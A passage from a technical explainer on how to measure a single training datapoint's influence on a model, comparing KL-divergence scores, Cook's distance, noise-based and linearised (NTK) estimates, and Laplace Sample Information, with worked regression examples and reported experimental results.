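
| Input and label | s² | Leave-one-in influence | Variance rule | Sample information | Half the variance across p1 |
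|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.413 | 0.516 | 0.332 | 0.266 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1.153 | 2.25 | 0.597 | 0.313 |
| 10 and 10 | 25 | 10.87 | 156.25 | 1.15 | 0.23 |

When the prediction variance is 0.01, all four columns nearly agree. When it is 1, the variance rule gives almost twice the correct answer, and when it is 25, the result is about 14 times too high. Adding more terms of the cumulant expansion would not fix these errors, because for these formulas the expansion converges only when s² is below 1.

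A large residual reduces the rule's accuracy much less. With r = 10 and s² = 0.01, the leave-one-in influence is 0.495 and the rule gives 0.500. In linear regression, the rule is therefore accurate even for a badly predicted point, as long as the models make very similar predictions.

The two directions also behave differently as the prediction variance s² grows. In the leave-one-in influence, the mean-shift part levels off at r²/2, while the narrowing part grows roughly in proportion to s². In sample information, the mean-shift part peaks at r²/8 when s² is 1 and then shrinks, because a given shift in the mean adds less to the divergence when the original distribution is wide. The narrowing part keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

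Frehr and colleagues give a regression formula that looks different:

KL(p0||p1) = s² − ½ ln(1 + 2s²) + r² − r² / (1 + 2s²)

The two formulas differ only because the paper's squared loss omits the factor ½, which implies a noise variance of ½. Dividing r² and s² by this variance doubles both, and substituting 2r² and 2s² into the formula for half the squared error gives the paper's formula.

The choice changes the scores as well as the constants. If we drop the ½ from every term of the total loss in the running example, including the prior, the mean of the weight stays at 1 but its variance halves to 0.125. The point with input 1 and label 3 then scores 0.813 nats instead of 0.413, because the mean-shift part doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the narrowing part stays the same. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same loss scale and temperature.

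### Cook's distance

The mean-shift part of each formula is closely related to Cook's distance, which combines a point's residual with a measure of how unusual its input is. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (2025) distinguishes leverage from influence. Leverage is the sensitivity of the fitted values to changes in the observed labels, and it depends only on the inputs. Influence is the effect of deleting an observation or changing its weight. A point with an unusual input has high leverage and pulls the fit towards its label, whatever the label is.

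Cook's distance measures a datapoint's influence by how much the model's predictions change when the point is deleted and the regression is refit. It is the sum of the squared changes in the predictions for all the training points, divided by the number of parameters and by the estimated noise variance. Pratola and colleagues explain that this is the product of one factor for the residual and another for leverage. They show the effect of leverage in a simulation with regression trees, where a large outlier in the middle of the input range affected the fit less than one at the edge.

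Cho defines a Bayesian version, which measures the shift in the posterior mean relative to the spread of the posterior. In the notation used here, with p1 as the reference, it is

C = r²s² / (1 + s²)

The mean-shift part of the leave-one-in influence is exactly C/2, and the mean-shift part of sample information is C/2 divided by 1 + s². For the point with input 1 and label 3, C is 0.8, which gives the mean-shift parts of 0.4 and 0.32 found earlier. With no prior and a known noise variance of 1, C is the ordinary Cook's distance multiplied by the number of parameters.

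Cho also writes sample information in terms of a single fit to the full data. Let e be the residual after training on the point, and let q be the point's leverage, which equals s² / (1 + s²). Then

KL(p1||p0) = ½ [ q e² / (1 − q) − ln(1 − q) − q ]

For the same point, e is 1.6 and q is 0.2, which again gives 0.332. Anyone who has fitted the regression once can score every training point this way.

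For other statistical models, Cho proves that the KL divergence approaches half of this Cook's distance as the dataset grows. For a fixed number of deleted observations, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/N², where N is the size of the dataset. The theorem requires regularity conditions and describes large samples, so it does little to justify the approximation for a point that substantially changes the spread of the posterior. The extreme case is the point with input 10 and label 10, whose Cook's distance is zero although its leave-one-in influence is 10.87 nats.

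### Removing detail from a datapoint

Frehr and colleagues developed the loss identity to work out how much less a coarse summary of a recording would influence a model than the full recording. A hearing aid or smart watch may send such a summary because it has too little bandwidth or battery power to send the raw recording.

Their analysis splits the full input into a coarse version and the missing detail. A first-order expansion then splits the loss on the full input into the loss on the coarse version and a correction for the detail. Let A be the variance of the coarse version's loss across p0, and B the variance of the correction. By the variance rule, the ratio of the two influences is approximately the ratio of the two loss variances, which depends on A, on B and on how the coarse loss and the correction vary together. Allowing for every possible correlation between them gives approximate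 bounds:

(1 − √(B/A))² ≤ influence of full version / influence of coarse version ≤ (1 + √(B/A))²

If B is 1% of A, the full version has between 0.81 and 1.21 times the influence of the coarse one. Within these bounds, extra detail could make a point less influential. If the coarse loss and the correction have a covariance of zero or more, the lower bound rises to 1 + B/A, so the full version is at least as influential as the coarse one.

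That condition often holds. In Frehr and colleagues' simulated linear regressions, fewer than 20% of points violated it when the researchers removed up to about 58% of the signal's energy, and about 35% did at the highest levels of removal. Violations occur when the detail moves the average prediction towards the label, or when uncertainty about the detail's effect offsets uncertainty about the rest of the prediction. In such cases, the models can disagree less about the full version than about the coarse one.

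The team also tested the theory on small neural networks trained to distinguish two classes of synthetic data. They used wavelets to separate each input into frequency bands, removed the one, two or three finest bands, and compressed the result to ten numbers. They trained 10,000 models and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. With one band missing, the full version had 1.01 times the influence of the coarse version. The ratio rose to 1.04 with two bands missing and 1.13 with three, where the bounds were 0.81 and 1.21.

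The variance rule predicted these ratios well. In another test with three bands removed, Frehr and colleagues varied the input from 2 to 100 numbers and the network from two to four hidden layers. The rule's error stayed below 3% even for the smallest network and was smaller for larger networks.

This support for the rule is limited because the 3% applies to a ratio of two divergences, in which errors in the same direction partly cancel. For example, for two regression points with a residual of 2 and prediction variances of 0.25 and 0.20, the rule overstates the influences by 25% and 20% but overstates their ratio by only 4%. The influences in the simulation were also small. With three bands removed, the full version exceeded the coarse one by 0.00184 nats and the ratio was 1.13, so the influence was only about 0.016 nats. The rule's accuracy for highly influential points in neural networks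 is still an open question.

Frehr and colleagues do not say in the main text or the appendix how they drew the 10,000 models. The models could come from ordinary training runs or from a method designed to sample the Gibbs distribution. This matters because the team calculated the "true" divergences from the loss identity, which is exact only for a Gibbs distribution. If the models came from ordinary training, the simulation still tests whether the variance rule approximates the identity, but it can't establish that either one measures how far training on the point would shift the parameters.

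## Networks with a single set of weights: added noise and linearised training

Practitioners usually train a network once, with one random seed. If the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches, retraining on the same data gives the same weights, apart from rounding differences. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, describe the parameter distribution here as a Dirac delta, which puts all its probability on one point.

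Suppose training gives weights θ0 without a datapoint and θ1 with it. If the two differ at all, p0 gives θ1 zero probability, so the ratio p1/p0 is infinite there and the sample information is infinite too. The leave-one-in influence is infinite for the same reason. The divergence is infinite whether the datapoint moved one weight by a billionth or changed the whole network, so it can't rank datapoints.

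Varying the seed doesn't always help. If the initial weights and number of steps are fixed, only finitely many batch orders are possible, so p0 and p1 each put all their probability on finitely many points, and the two sets of points will rarely coincide. Random initial weights spread the distributions out, but this spread may shrink during training. In the running example, every run approaches the same weight wherever it starts, so the divergence grows without limit as training continues.

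Another solution is to train with a noisier algorithm, such as Langevin dynamics. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that such algorithms perform worse than standard training, so the scores would describe models that few people use.

### Adding noise to the trained weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues instead leave training alone and add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the finished weights. The two point masses become two Gaussians with the same shape, centred on θ0 and θ1. Their normalising constants cancel, so the log ratio is

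log( p1 / p0 ) = ½(θ − θ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ0) − ½(θ − θ1)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ1)

Averaged over p1, the noise contributes equally to both terms and drops out. Only the shift between the centres remains:

KL(p1||p0) = ½(θ1 − θ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ1 − θ0)

This is half the squared change in the weights, measured in units of the noise. If the noise is independent across weights, the formula divides each weight's change by the standard deviation of that weight's noise, squares the results, adds them up and halves the total.

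In the running example, adding the point with input 1 and label 3 changes the weight an exact solver returns from 1 to 1.4. The score for this change is 0.32 nats with noise of variance 0.25, and 8 nats with variance 0.01. A score in nats therefore means little without the noise level.

Swapping θ0 and θ1 leaves the formula unchanged, so leave-one-in influence and sample information are now equal. Both Gaussians have the same covariance, so the formula has no term for the narrowing of the distribution. Without that term, the point with input 10 and label 10 scores zero because it leaves the trained weight at 1.

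The noise can be left out of the model that people use. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) compare choosing the noise to choosing a unit of measurement. They also distinguish this noise from the randomness of SGD, which researchers largely cannot control.

Golatkar and colleagues show that if the seed varies and the same noise is added to every run, the divergence between the weight distributions with and without the datapoint is at most the average of the fixed-seed scores. It can be far smaller. Suppose there are two equally likely seeds, and adding the datapoint changes a weight from 0 to 1 under one seed and from 1 to 0 under the other. Both runs change, but the distribution over runs is unchanged. A fixed-seed score therefore measures the effect on a particular run, which may overstate the effect on the distribution.

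### How the choice of noise changes the ranking

Doubling the noise covariance Σ halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but changing the relative amount of noise in different weights can reverse the order. For example, a model might have two weights, with datapoint A moving the first by 0.2 and datapoint B moving the second by 0.1.

| Standard deviation of the noise (first weight, second weight) | Score of A (nats) | Score of B (nats) |
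|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |

Adding equal noise to every weight is the simplest choice, and it reduces the score to squared distance. But the score then depends on the units of each weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues also note that the parts of a network differ in scale and in importance to the output. They propose two alternatives, one that uses the Fisher information matrix to convert changes in weights into changes in predictions, and another that uses the randomness of SGD.

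### Noise from stochastic gradient descent

SGD with a constant learning rate doesn't come to rest at the minimum of the loss. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep jittering. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) models the jitter as a continuous process with Gaussian gradient noise. In this model, the weights settle into a Gaussian steady state around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that solves

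HΣ + ΣH = (η/b) G

Here H is the Hessian of the loss, η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and G is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. With a single weight, the variance is ηG/(2bH). It grows with the learning rate and the gradient noise, and shrinks with larger batches and sharper curvature.

Harutyunyan and colleagues use this Σ as the added noise and prove that the score then equals the sample information of SGD in its steady state. The choice of noise is then no longer arbitrary, because the score compares each shift with the random variation that training produces anyway. The proof assumes a regularised squared loss, a network that is linear in its weights, a G that is roughly constant near the minimum, and a Σ that does not change when the datapoint is removed.

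Assuming that Σ is unchanged ignores the narrowing effect and also hides the return of the infinite divergence. Gradient noise exists only in directions that the training examples' gradients span. When such a network has more weights than data, a datapoint's gradient usually has a component outside the span of the other examples' gradients. Without that datapoint, SGD has no noise in that component's direction, so the exact divergence between the two steady states is again infinite.

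Even with the assumption, Σ has no inverse in this setting. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that G lacks full rank whenever the number of examples times the number of outputs is smaller than the number of weights, which is normal for neural networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* suggests adding a very small, equal amount of noise to all the gradients. This makes Σ invertible, but a shift in a direction with almost no natural noise can then dominate the score, whose size depends on how much noise the researcher added.

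The shape of Σ depends heavily on the shape of the gradient noise. Suppose the loss in the two-weight example curves 16 times as sharply along the second weight as along the first. If the gradient noise is equal in both directions, as in Langevin dynamics, Σ is proportional to the inverse Hessian. The first weight's standard deviation is then four times the second's, as in the second row of the table, and B scores higher. If the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, the curvature cancels and Σ is the same in every direction, so A scores higher. Under squared error, the noise is roughly proportional to the Hessian when the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs.

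Research since 2021 has not settled which case describes real networks. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, analysed simple linear networks. In a one-layer network with only slightly fewer weights than data, the gradient noise deviated notably from the Hessian. In a two-layer network, the weights varied less in flatter directions, the opposite of the Langevin pattern. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes an earlier study that found the same relation in image-recognition networks, where the weights varied more in directions in which the loss curved more sharply. If that holds generally, substituting the inverse Hessian for SGD's covariance could rank datapoints in reverse order.

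Solving for Σ is also impractical for a large network, because the time required grows with the cube of the number of weights. For GPT-2 small, Σ alone would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method for estimating weight changes on plain squared distance.

### Linearised networks

The formula still requires θ0, which normally means retraining without the datapoint. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the network with its first-order expansion around the initial weights:

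f_lin(x) = f_init(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_init)

Here f_init(x) is the network's output before training, and g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The linearised network is a linear function of its weights, though it can be a complicated function of its input x. Training it with squared error is therefore linear regression with the gradients g(x) as inputs.

The approximation is good only near the initial weights. For example, if a model predicts θ²x and starts at θ = 1, its linearised version predicts (2θ − 1)x. At θ = 1.1, the model multiplies the input by 1.21 and the linearised version multiplies it by 1.2. At θ = 2, the factors are 4 and 3.

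Training depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix K that holds the dot product of the gradients for every pair of training examples:

K_ij = g(x_i)ᵀ g(x_j)

A large entry means that a training step on example j has a strong effect on the prediction for example i. For a linearised network with one output, the weights after gradient descent for time t are

θ_t = θ_init + J (K + λI)⁻¹ [ I − exp(−η(K + λI)t) ] (y − f_init)

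The columns of J are the gradients g(x_i), and y − f_init lists the errors before training. The penalty λ pulls the weights towards their initial values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. As t grows, the exponential tends to zero and the weights converge to the minimum. For gradient descent in discrete steps, Harutyunyan replaces the exponential with repeated multiplication.

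The running example is already linear, so the formula is exact for it. Every gradient is 1, every entry of K is 1, λ is 1 and the initial weight can be 0. At convergence, the formula gives weights of 1 and 1.4, as before. If training stops when ηt = 0.1, the weights are only 0.33 and 0.55, so the datapoint has moved the weight by 0.22 instead of 0.4. A datapoint's score depends on the length of training, whereas influence functions rely on the assumption that training has converged.

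The closed formula depends on squared error. Harutyunyan and colleagues justify using squared error for classifiers by citing evidence that it works about as well as cross-entropy. For logistic regression, *TRAK* (2023), a data attribution method for large models, instead estimates leave-one-out effects with one step of Newton's method.

### Removing a datapoint by formula

Deleting a datapoint deletes one row and one column of K. Inverting the smaller matrix from scratch would take time proportional to the cube of the number of datapoints, but updating the existing inverse takes only quadratic time. Write M for the inverse of K + λI, m_i for its column for the deleted point and m_ii for that column's diagonal entry. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, give the update in a compact form:

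M without point i = M − m_i m_iᵀ / m_ii

At convergence, the change in the weights is therefore

θ1 − θ0 = J m_i × [ m_iᵀ(y − f_init) / m_ii ]

The expression in square brackets is the residual r. For the fourth point in the running example, m_i is (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.8). The residual is then 1.6/0.8 = 2 and J m_i is 0.2, so the weight shifts by 0.4.

Influence functions give 0.32 for the same point. The difference comes from the point's leverage, q. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) quotes a 1974 result by Miller that the exact leave-one-out change in linear regression equals the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − q. Here q is 0.2. If q were 0.9, the influence function would give a tenth of the true change. Leverage can be high in a large network because the network has enough weights to fit almost any single label. This is consistent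 with *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), which describes influence functions as comparatively inaccurate for models with very many parameters.

Computing K is the slowest step for a large network, because each gradient has one entry per weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues estimate the dot products from 2,000 randomly chosen weights in each layer, sampling layers separately because gradients can differ in size between them. If training stops before convergence, they also update the eigendecomposition of K for each deleted point, again in quadratic time.

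Scoring all n datapoints takes time that grows with the cube of n, plus the time for n passes through the training data. The method therefore scales better with network size than with dataset size. For 1,000 examples and one output, K has a million entries, but for a million examples it would have a trillion. The method does not require training the network, so researchers can compute scores in advance.

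### Comparison with retraining

In 2021, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining networks without individual examples. Their two tasks, each with 1,000 training examples, were telling handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST and telling cats from dogs. For each example, they measured the squared distance between the weights trained with and without it, and the squared change in the outputs on 1,000 validation examples. They correlated these measurements with the estimates from the linearised network and from influence functions.

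For the digits, the team used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a small convolutional network. They trained the convolutional network both from scratch and after pretraining on handwritten letters. For cats and dogs, they used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two larger image networks pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection.

| Network | Penalty λ | Weights: linearised | Weights: influence functions | Predictions: linearised | Predictions: influence functions |
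|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, from scratch | 0 | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Convolutional, from scratch | 0 | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Convolutional, pretrained | 0 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0 | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.877 | 0.530 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0 | 0.968 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.715 |
| Fully connected, from scratch | 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
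| Convolutional, from scratch | 1,000 | −0.012 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.407 |
| Convolutional, pretrained | 1,000 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 1,000 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1,000 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

Linearisation worked well for the wide network and the pretrained ones, and it was about 30 times faster than influence functions. It had the higher correlation in 13 of the 20 comparisons. However, influence functions estimated weight changes better for four of the five networks with the penalty on.

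The linear approximation fails most clearly for the convolutional network trained from scratch. Random batches can't explain this, because each batch contained the whole training set. Pretraining the same network raised the correlation for weight changes from 0.193 to 0.870. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weights moving less during training, because a pretrained network already has useful features. The smaller movement keeps the first-order expansion accurate. Width helps for a similar reason, since each weight in a wide network needs to move only a little.

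Pretraining may also make the retraining comparison more stable. Removing an example is a small disturbance, and in Kwok and colleagues' experiment, such disturbances mattered far more at the very start of training than slightly later. If the removal sends a network trained from scratch to a different low-loss region, a local approximation is unlikely to predict the distance.

Harutyunyan and colleagues expected the penalty to help too, because it keeps the weights close to their starting point. The penalty improved the linearised estimates for the pretrained convolutional network and ResNet-18, but for ResNet-50 the correlation for predictions fell from 0.895 to 0.519.

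A high correlation means the estimates are close to a linear function of the true values, but they could all be too large or too small by the same factor. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using linearisation to rank datapoints than for the accuracy of the scores in nats.

### Later tests of linearisation

To test the effect of width, Zhang and Zhang trained only the first layer of two-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the 40 most influential training points, they compared the kernel's estimates of the change in test loss with the results of leave-one-out retraining. As the width rose from 10,000 to 80,000 units, the correlation rose from 0.977 to 0.996 on MNIST and from 0.968 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10. The method worked at widths far below those covered by their theorem, which guarantees accuracy only when the width grows with at least the eighth power of the number of datapoints.

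*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) uses very wide networks to avoid adding noise to a finished model. As a network's width tends to infinity, random initial weights make its outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Conditioning this process on data with and without a point gives two distributions of predictions, and the KL divergence between them is finite when the labels are noisy. The shift in the mean prediction matched retrained networks more closely than influence functions did. Computing the scores took 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 100 hours for retraining.

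In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded that models built on approximate NTKs are effective substitutes for the ordinary networks they imitate. This supports using the kernel to describe a trained network, but predicting what happens when a datapoint is missing is a different test.

The most recent work concerns language models, which almost always start from pretrained weights. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the NTK of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A change in size only speeds up or slows down training, so the initial kernel still approximately describes the course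 of training. However, at a similarity of 0.99, their theorem allows the error in the outputs' rate of change to be up to 14% of the size of the initial kernel times the loss gradient.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a larger gap. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and varying a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, then measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearised version. Without the penalty, the divergence was 0.210 on a grammar task and 0.540 on a sentiment task. A moderate penalty reduced these to 0.138 and 0.433 with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced them to 0.106 and 0.320, but accuracy fell by about five percentage points on the grammar task and two on the sentiment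 task.

Starting from pretrained weights therefore does not guarantee that linearisation is accurate. These gaps describe whole fine-tuning runs, and the effect of one datapoint among thousands may be much smaller than the approximation error. Linearisation can still rank datapoints well if its errors are nearly the same with and without the datapoint, because subtracting one set of weights from the other then cancels most of the error.

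## Fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights

Adding noise to the trained weights gives a finite divergence, but the researcher has to choose the noise. The Laplace approximation instead sets the Gaussian's spread from the curvature of the training loss. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss curves gently, because nearby weights fit the data about as well as the trained ones, and narrow where it curves sharply. Kaiser and colleagues use this approximation to estimate the sample information of datapoints without linearising the network.

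### From curvature to covariance

Write θ̂ for the trained weights and H for the Hessian of the total loss there. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so close to θ̂ the loss is approximately quadratic:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Substituting this into the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. In the running example, the total loss 2(θ − 1)² + 1 has a second derivative of 4, so the variance is 0.25. This matches the exact posterior because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network, the Gaussian describes the posterior only near one solution.

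H must be the Hessian of the total loss, including any weight decay. Using the Hessian of the average loss over N datapoints instead would make the variance N times too large.

### Laplace Sample Information

To score a datapoint, Kaiser and colleagues train the network with the point and again without it, fit a Gaussian to each result, and compute KL(p1||p0) between the two Gaussians. They call this Laplace Sample Information (LSI). Let θ1 and H1 be the weights and Hessian with the point, θ0 and H0 those without it, and K the number of weights. Then

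LSI = ½ [ tr(H0 H1⁻¹) − K + (θ1 − θ0)ᵀ H0 (θ1 − θ0) + ln( det H1 / det H0 ) ]

Kaiser and colleagues write the formula with covariances, and their printed version omits a determinant from the denominator of the last term.

The term containing θ1 − θ0 measures how far the weights moved and counts movement more heavily in directions where the loss without the point curves sharply. The trace compares the widths of the two Gaussians and equals K if they have the same shape. The logarithm compares their volumes. Together, the trace, K and the logarithm measure the change in shape, and their sum is never negative.

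Take the point with input 2 and label 4 from the earlier table. Adding it raises the curvature from 4 to 8 and moves the weight from 1 to 1.5, so

LSI = ½ [ 4/8 − 1 + 0.5² × 4 + ln(8/4) ] = ½ [ 0.5 − 1 + 1 + 0.693 ] = 0.597

This is exactly the sample information found before.

The method is hard to apply to a network because the Hessian has K² entries and the network must be retrained. Kaiser and colleagues keep only the Hessian's diagonal. They also replace the full network with a probe, a small classifier that takes its inputs from a pretrained network with fixed weights. Retraining the probe is at least a thousand times faster than retraining the full network. Scoring the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 took about 18 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or 1.3 seconds per image.

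### Scoring a point without retraining

A further approximation removes the retraining altogether. The weights θ1 minimise the sum of L, the loss on the other data, and ℓ, the loss on the point, so at θ1 the gradients of L and ℓ cancel. Let g be the gradient of ℓ there. If L is quadratic, its gradient at θ1 is H0(θ1 − θ0), which gives

θ1 − θ0 = −H0⁻¹ g

Substituting this into the part of LSI that measures the shift gives

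½(θ1 − θ0)ᵀ H0 (θ1 − θ0) = ½ gᵀ H0⁻¹ g

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) has a relation of the same form and notes that a datapoint changes the estimate most when its gradient points in a flat direction of the loss.

In a large dataset, one point usually changes the Hessian very little, so the full-data Hessian H can replace H0, and the estimate becomes ½gᵀH⁻¹g. An influence function estimates how much removing one point changes the loss at another by multiplying one point's gradient, H⁻¹ and the other point's gradient. When both are the same point, the product is gᵀH⁻¹g, the estimated rise in that point's loss when it is removed. Sample information is therefore roughly half of a point's influence on its own loss. The leave-one-in influence has the same leading term, which is consistent with the earlier result that the two divergences add up to the fall in the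 point's expected loss.

The estimate also agrees with the variance rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) shows that, under a Laplace approximation, the covariance between the losses on two points is, to leading order, their influence function. When the two points are the same, the covariance is the variance of that point's loss, and half of it is ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The table compares the exact sample information with the estimate, using each of the two Hessians.

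| Input and label | Sample information | ½gᵀH0⁻¹g | ½gᵀH⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2.2 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.256 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 and 10 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |

With H0, the estimate equals the shift term exactly and omits only the narrowing term. Using H instead multiplies the estimate by 1 − q, where q is the point's leverage, which halves the estimate for the point with input 2. When the prediction variance s² is small, the narrowing term is about s⁴/4, compared with r²s²/2 for the shift term, so omitting it rarely matters unless the residual r is also small. Like Cook's distance, the estimate is zero for the point with input 10 and label 10.

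Updating the full inverse gives H0⁻¹ for each point without a new inversion for each one, as with the kernel matrix of a linearised network. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses the Woodbury identity to do this for linear models.

### Prediction error times prediction variance

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from Bayes' rule. Adding a datapoint multiplies the posterior by the point's likelihood, so removing it means dividing by that likelihood. When both are Gaussian, we can do this by subtracting the likelihood's precision (the inverse of the variance) from the posterior's, and doing the same for the precision times the mean.

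When the dataset includes the point with input 2 and label 4, these quantities are 8 and 12. The point contributed x² = 4 and xy = 8. Subtracting these leaves 4 and 4, which define p0, a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The same subtraction works for groups of points, because their contributions add.

A neural network's losses are not quadratic, so the memory-perturbation equation approximates each datapoint's contribution from the gradient and curvature of its loss, then subtracts it. The equation is exact for linear regression. It reduces to the influence function when the posterior is a Laplace approximation and the gradient and curvature are evaluated only at the trained weights.

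For Gaussian posteriors, Nickl and colleagues show that the equation has a simple consequence:

change in the model's output at the point ≈ prediction error × prediction variance

In the regression, the model predicts 3 for the point labelled 4, so the error is 1. The prediction variance without the point is also 1. Multiplying the two gives an estimated change of 1 when the point is removed, which matches the prediction's actual fall from 3 to 2. Using the full-data variance of 0.5 instead would give an estimate of 0.5.

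The shift part of sample information also depends on the error and the variance, but it is half the squared error times the variance. In a classifier, the error is the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently has almost no shift.

Nickl and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of actually retraining three small image classifiers, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The estimated changes in predictions correlated well with the true ones and roughly preserved the ranking of examples.

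Such estimates leave out an adjustment that Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, calls the correction. A Gaussian posterior in effect stores a simplified version of every datapoint's loss, fitted around the current weights. Removing one point moves the weights, so the simplified losses of all the other points are out of date and need adjusting. The memory-perturbation equation ignores this correction, and the influence function approximates it by assuming that each loss is quadratic.

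The correction can be large. Suppose a model has one weight, the loss on the existing data is θ⁴, and the new point's loss is ½(θ − 1)². Training with the point gives a weight of 0.5, and training without it gives 0. At 0.5, the curvature of θ⁴ is 3, and a quadratic fitted to θ⁴ there has its minimum at 0.33. An estimate based on that quadratic would be only a third of the true change.

Khan suggests two remedies, using a more flexible family of posteriors or explicitly trying to reduce the correction. He also derives KL(p1||p0) for approximate posteriors by extending Lindley's information gain, a 1956 measure of how much an observation changes a Bayesian's beliefs. The extended formula includes terms for how the other points' simplified losses change, and these terms cancel in the exact version.

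### Agreement between approximations

Kaiser and colleagues computed LSI on CIFAR-10 using the full Hessian, its diagonal, and a Kronecker-factored approximation (K-FAC). K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The diagonal and K-FAC scores both had Spearman rank correlations above 0.9 with the full-Hessian scores, where 1 means identical rankings.

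This comparison used a last-layer probe. If the probe is a single linear layer with weight decay, its loss has only one minimum, so the test provides little evidence about deep networks.

In a second test, they scored 400 CIFAR-10 images with a network that has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, retraining the whole network for each image. Scores from all the network's weights had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from the probe. Scores from the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all the weights and 0.90 with those from the probe. The probe is evidently a good substitute for ranking images in a small network, though not for finding their exact positions, since a correlation of 0.93 over 400 images corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 43 places in the ranking.

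High correlations don't show whether the size of the divergence is right, as with the retraining tests of linearised networks. On CIFAR-10, Kaiser and colleagues plot LSI scores on a scale from 0 to about 0.06 nats, and these tests can't show whether 0.06 should have been 0.006 or 0.6. They also compare one Laplace approximation with another, so an error common to both would go unnoticed.

The diagonal approximation can get individual scores badly wrong. Suppose two weights have the Hessian

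H = [ 1, 0.9 ; 0.9, 1 ]

Moving both weights up by 0.5 adds 0.475 nats to the score, while moving one up and the other down by 0.5 adds only 0.025 nats because the two changes largely compensate for each other. The diagonal approximation gives 0.25 nats in both cases.

Nickl and colleagues had much less success with a diagonal Hessian. During SGD training, they used sensitivities to estimate the average loss on left-out examples and compared the estimate with the test loss. The diagonal Hessian did "not work very well", K-FAC was better, and both got worse when the model overfitted. Their task was harder than LSI's in two ways. LSI gets the weight change by retraining and uses the Hessian only to weigh it, whereas they also had to estimate the change from the Hessian. To predict a loss, they also needed sensitivities of the right size, not only in the right order.

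Comparisons with other measures give LSI mixed support. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from three classes, Kaiser and colleagues found that LSI correlated only weakly with the linearised-network scores of Harutyunyan and colleagues, although both estimate how much one datapoint changes the weights. LSI correlated strongly with pointwise sliced mutual information, which measures dependence through random one-dimensional projections. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to linearisation. That is plausible, but without a true value for comparison, either method could be the inaccurate one.

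LSI also misses some of the randomness of training. Kaiser and colleagues trained models with a differentially private version of SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds noise. Tighter clipping lowered the scores, but the amount of noise made no visible difference. Noise makes a single datapoint harder to detect in the finished weights, so it should reduce the divergence between the two distributions over training runs. But LSI sets the width of its Gaussians from the curvature of the loss, so extra training noise does not widen them. LSI is therefore better read as an estimate for the posterior than for the distribution over runs.

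### Flat directions

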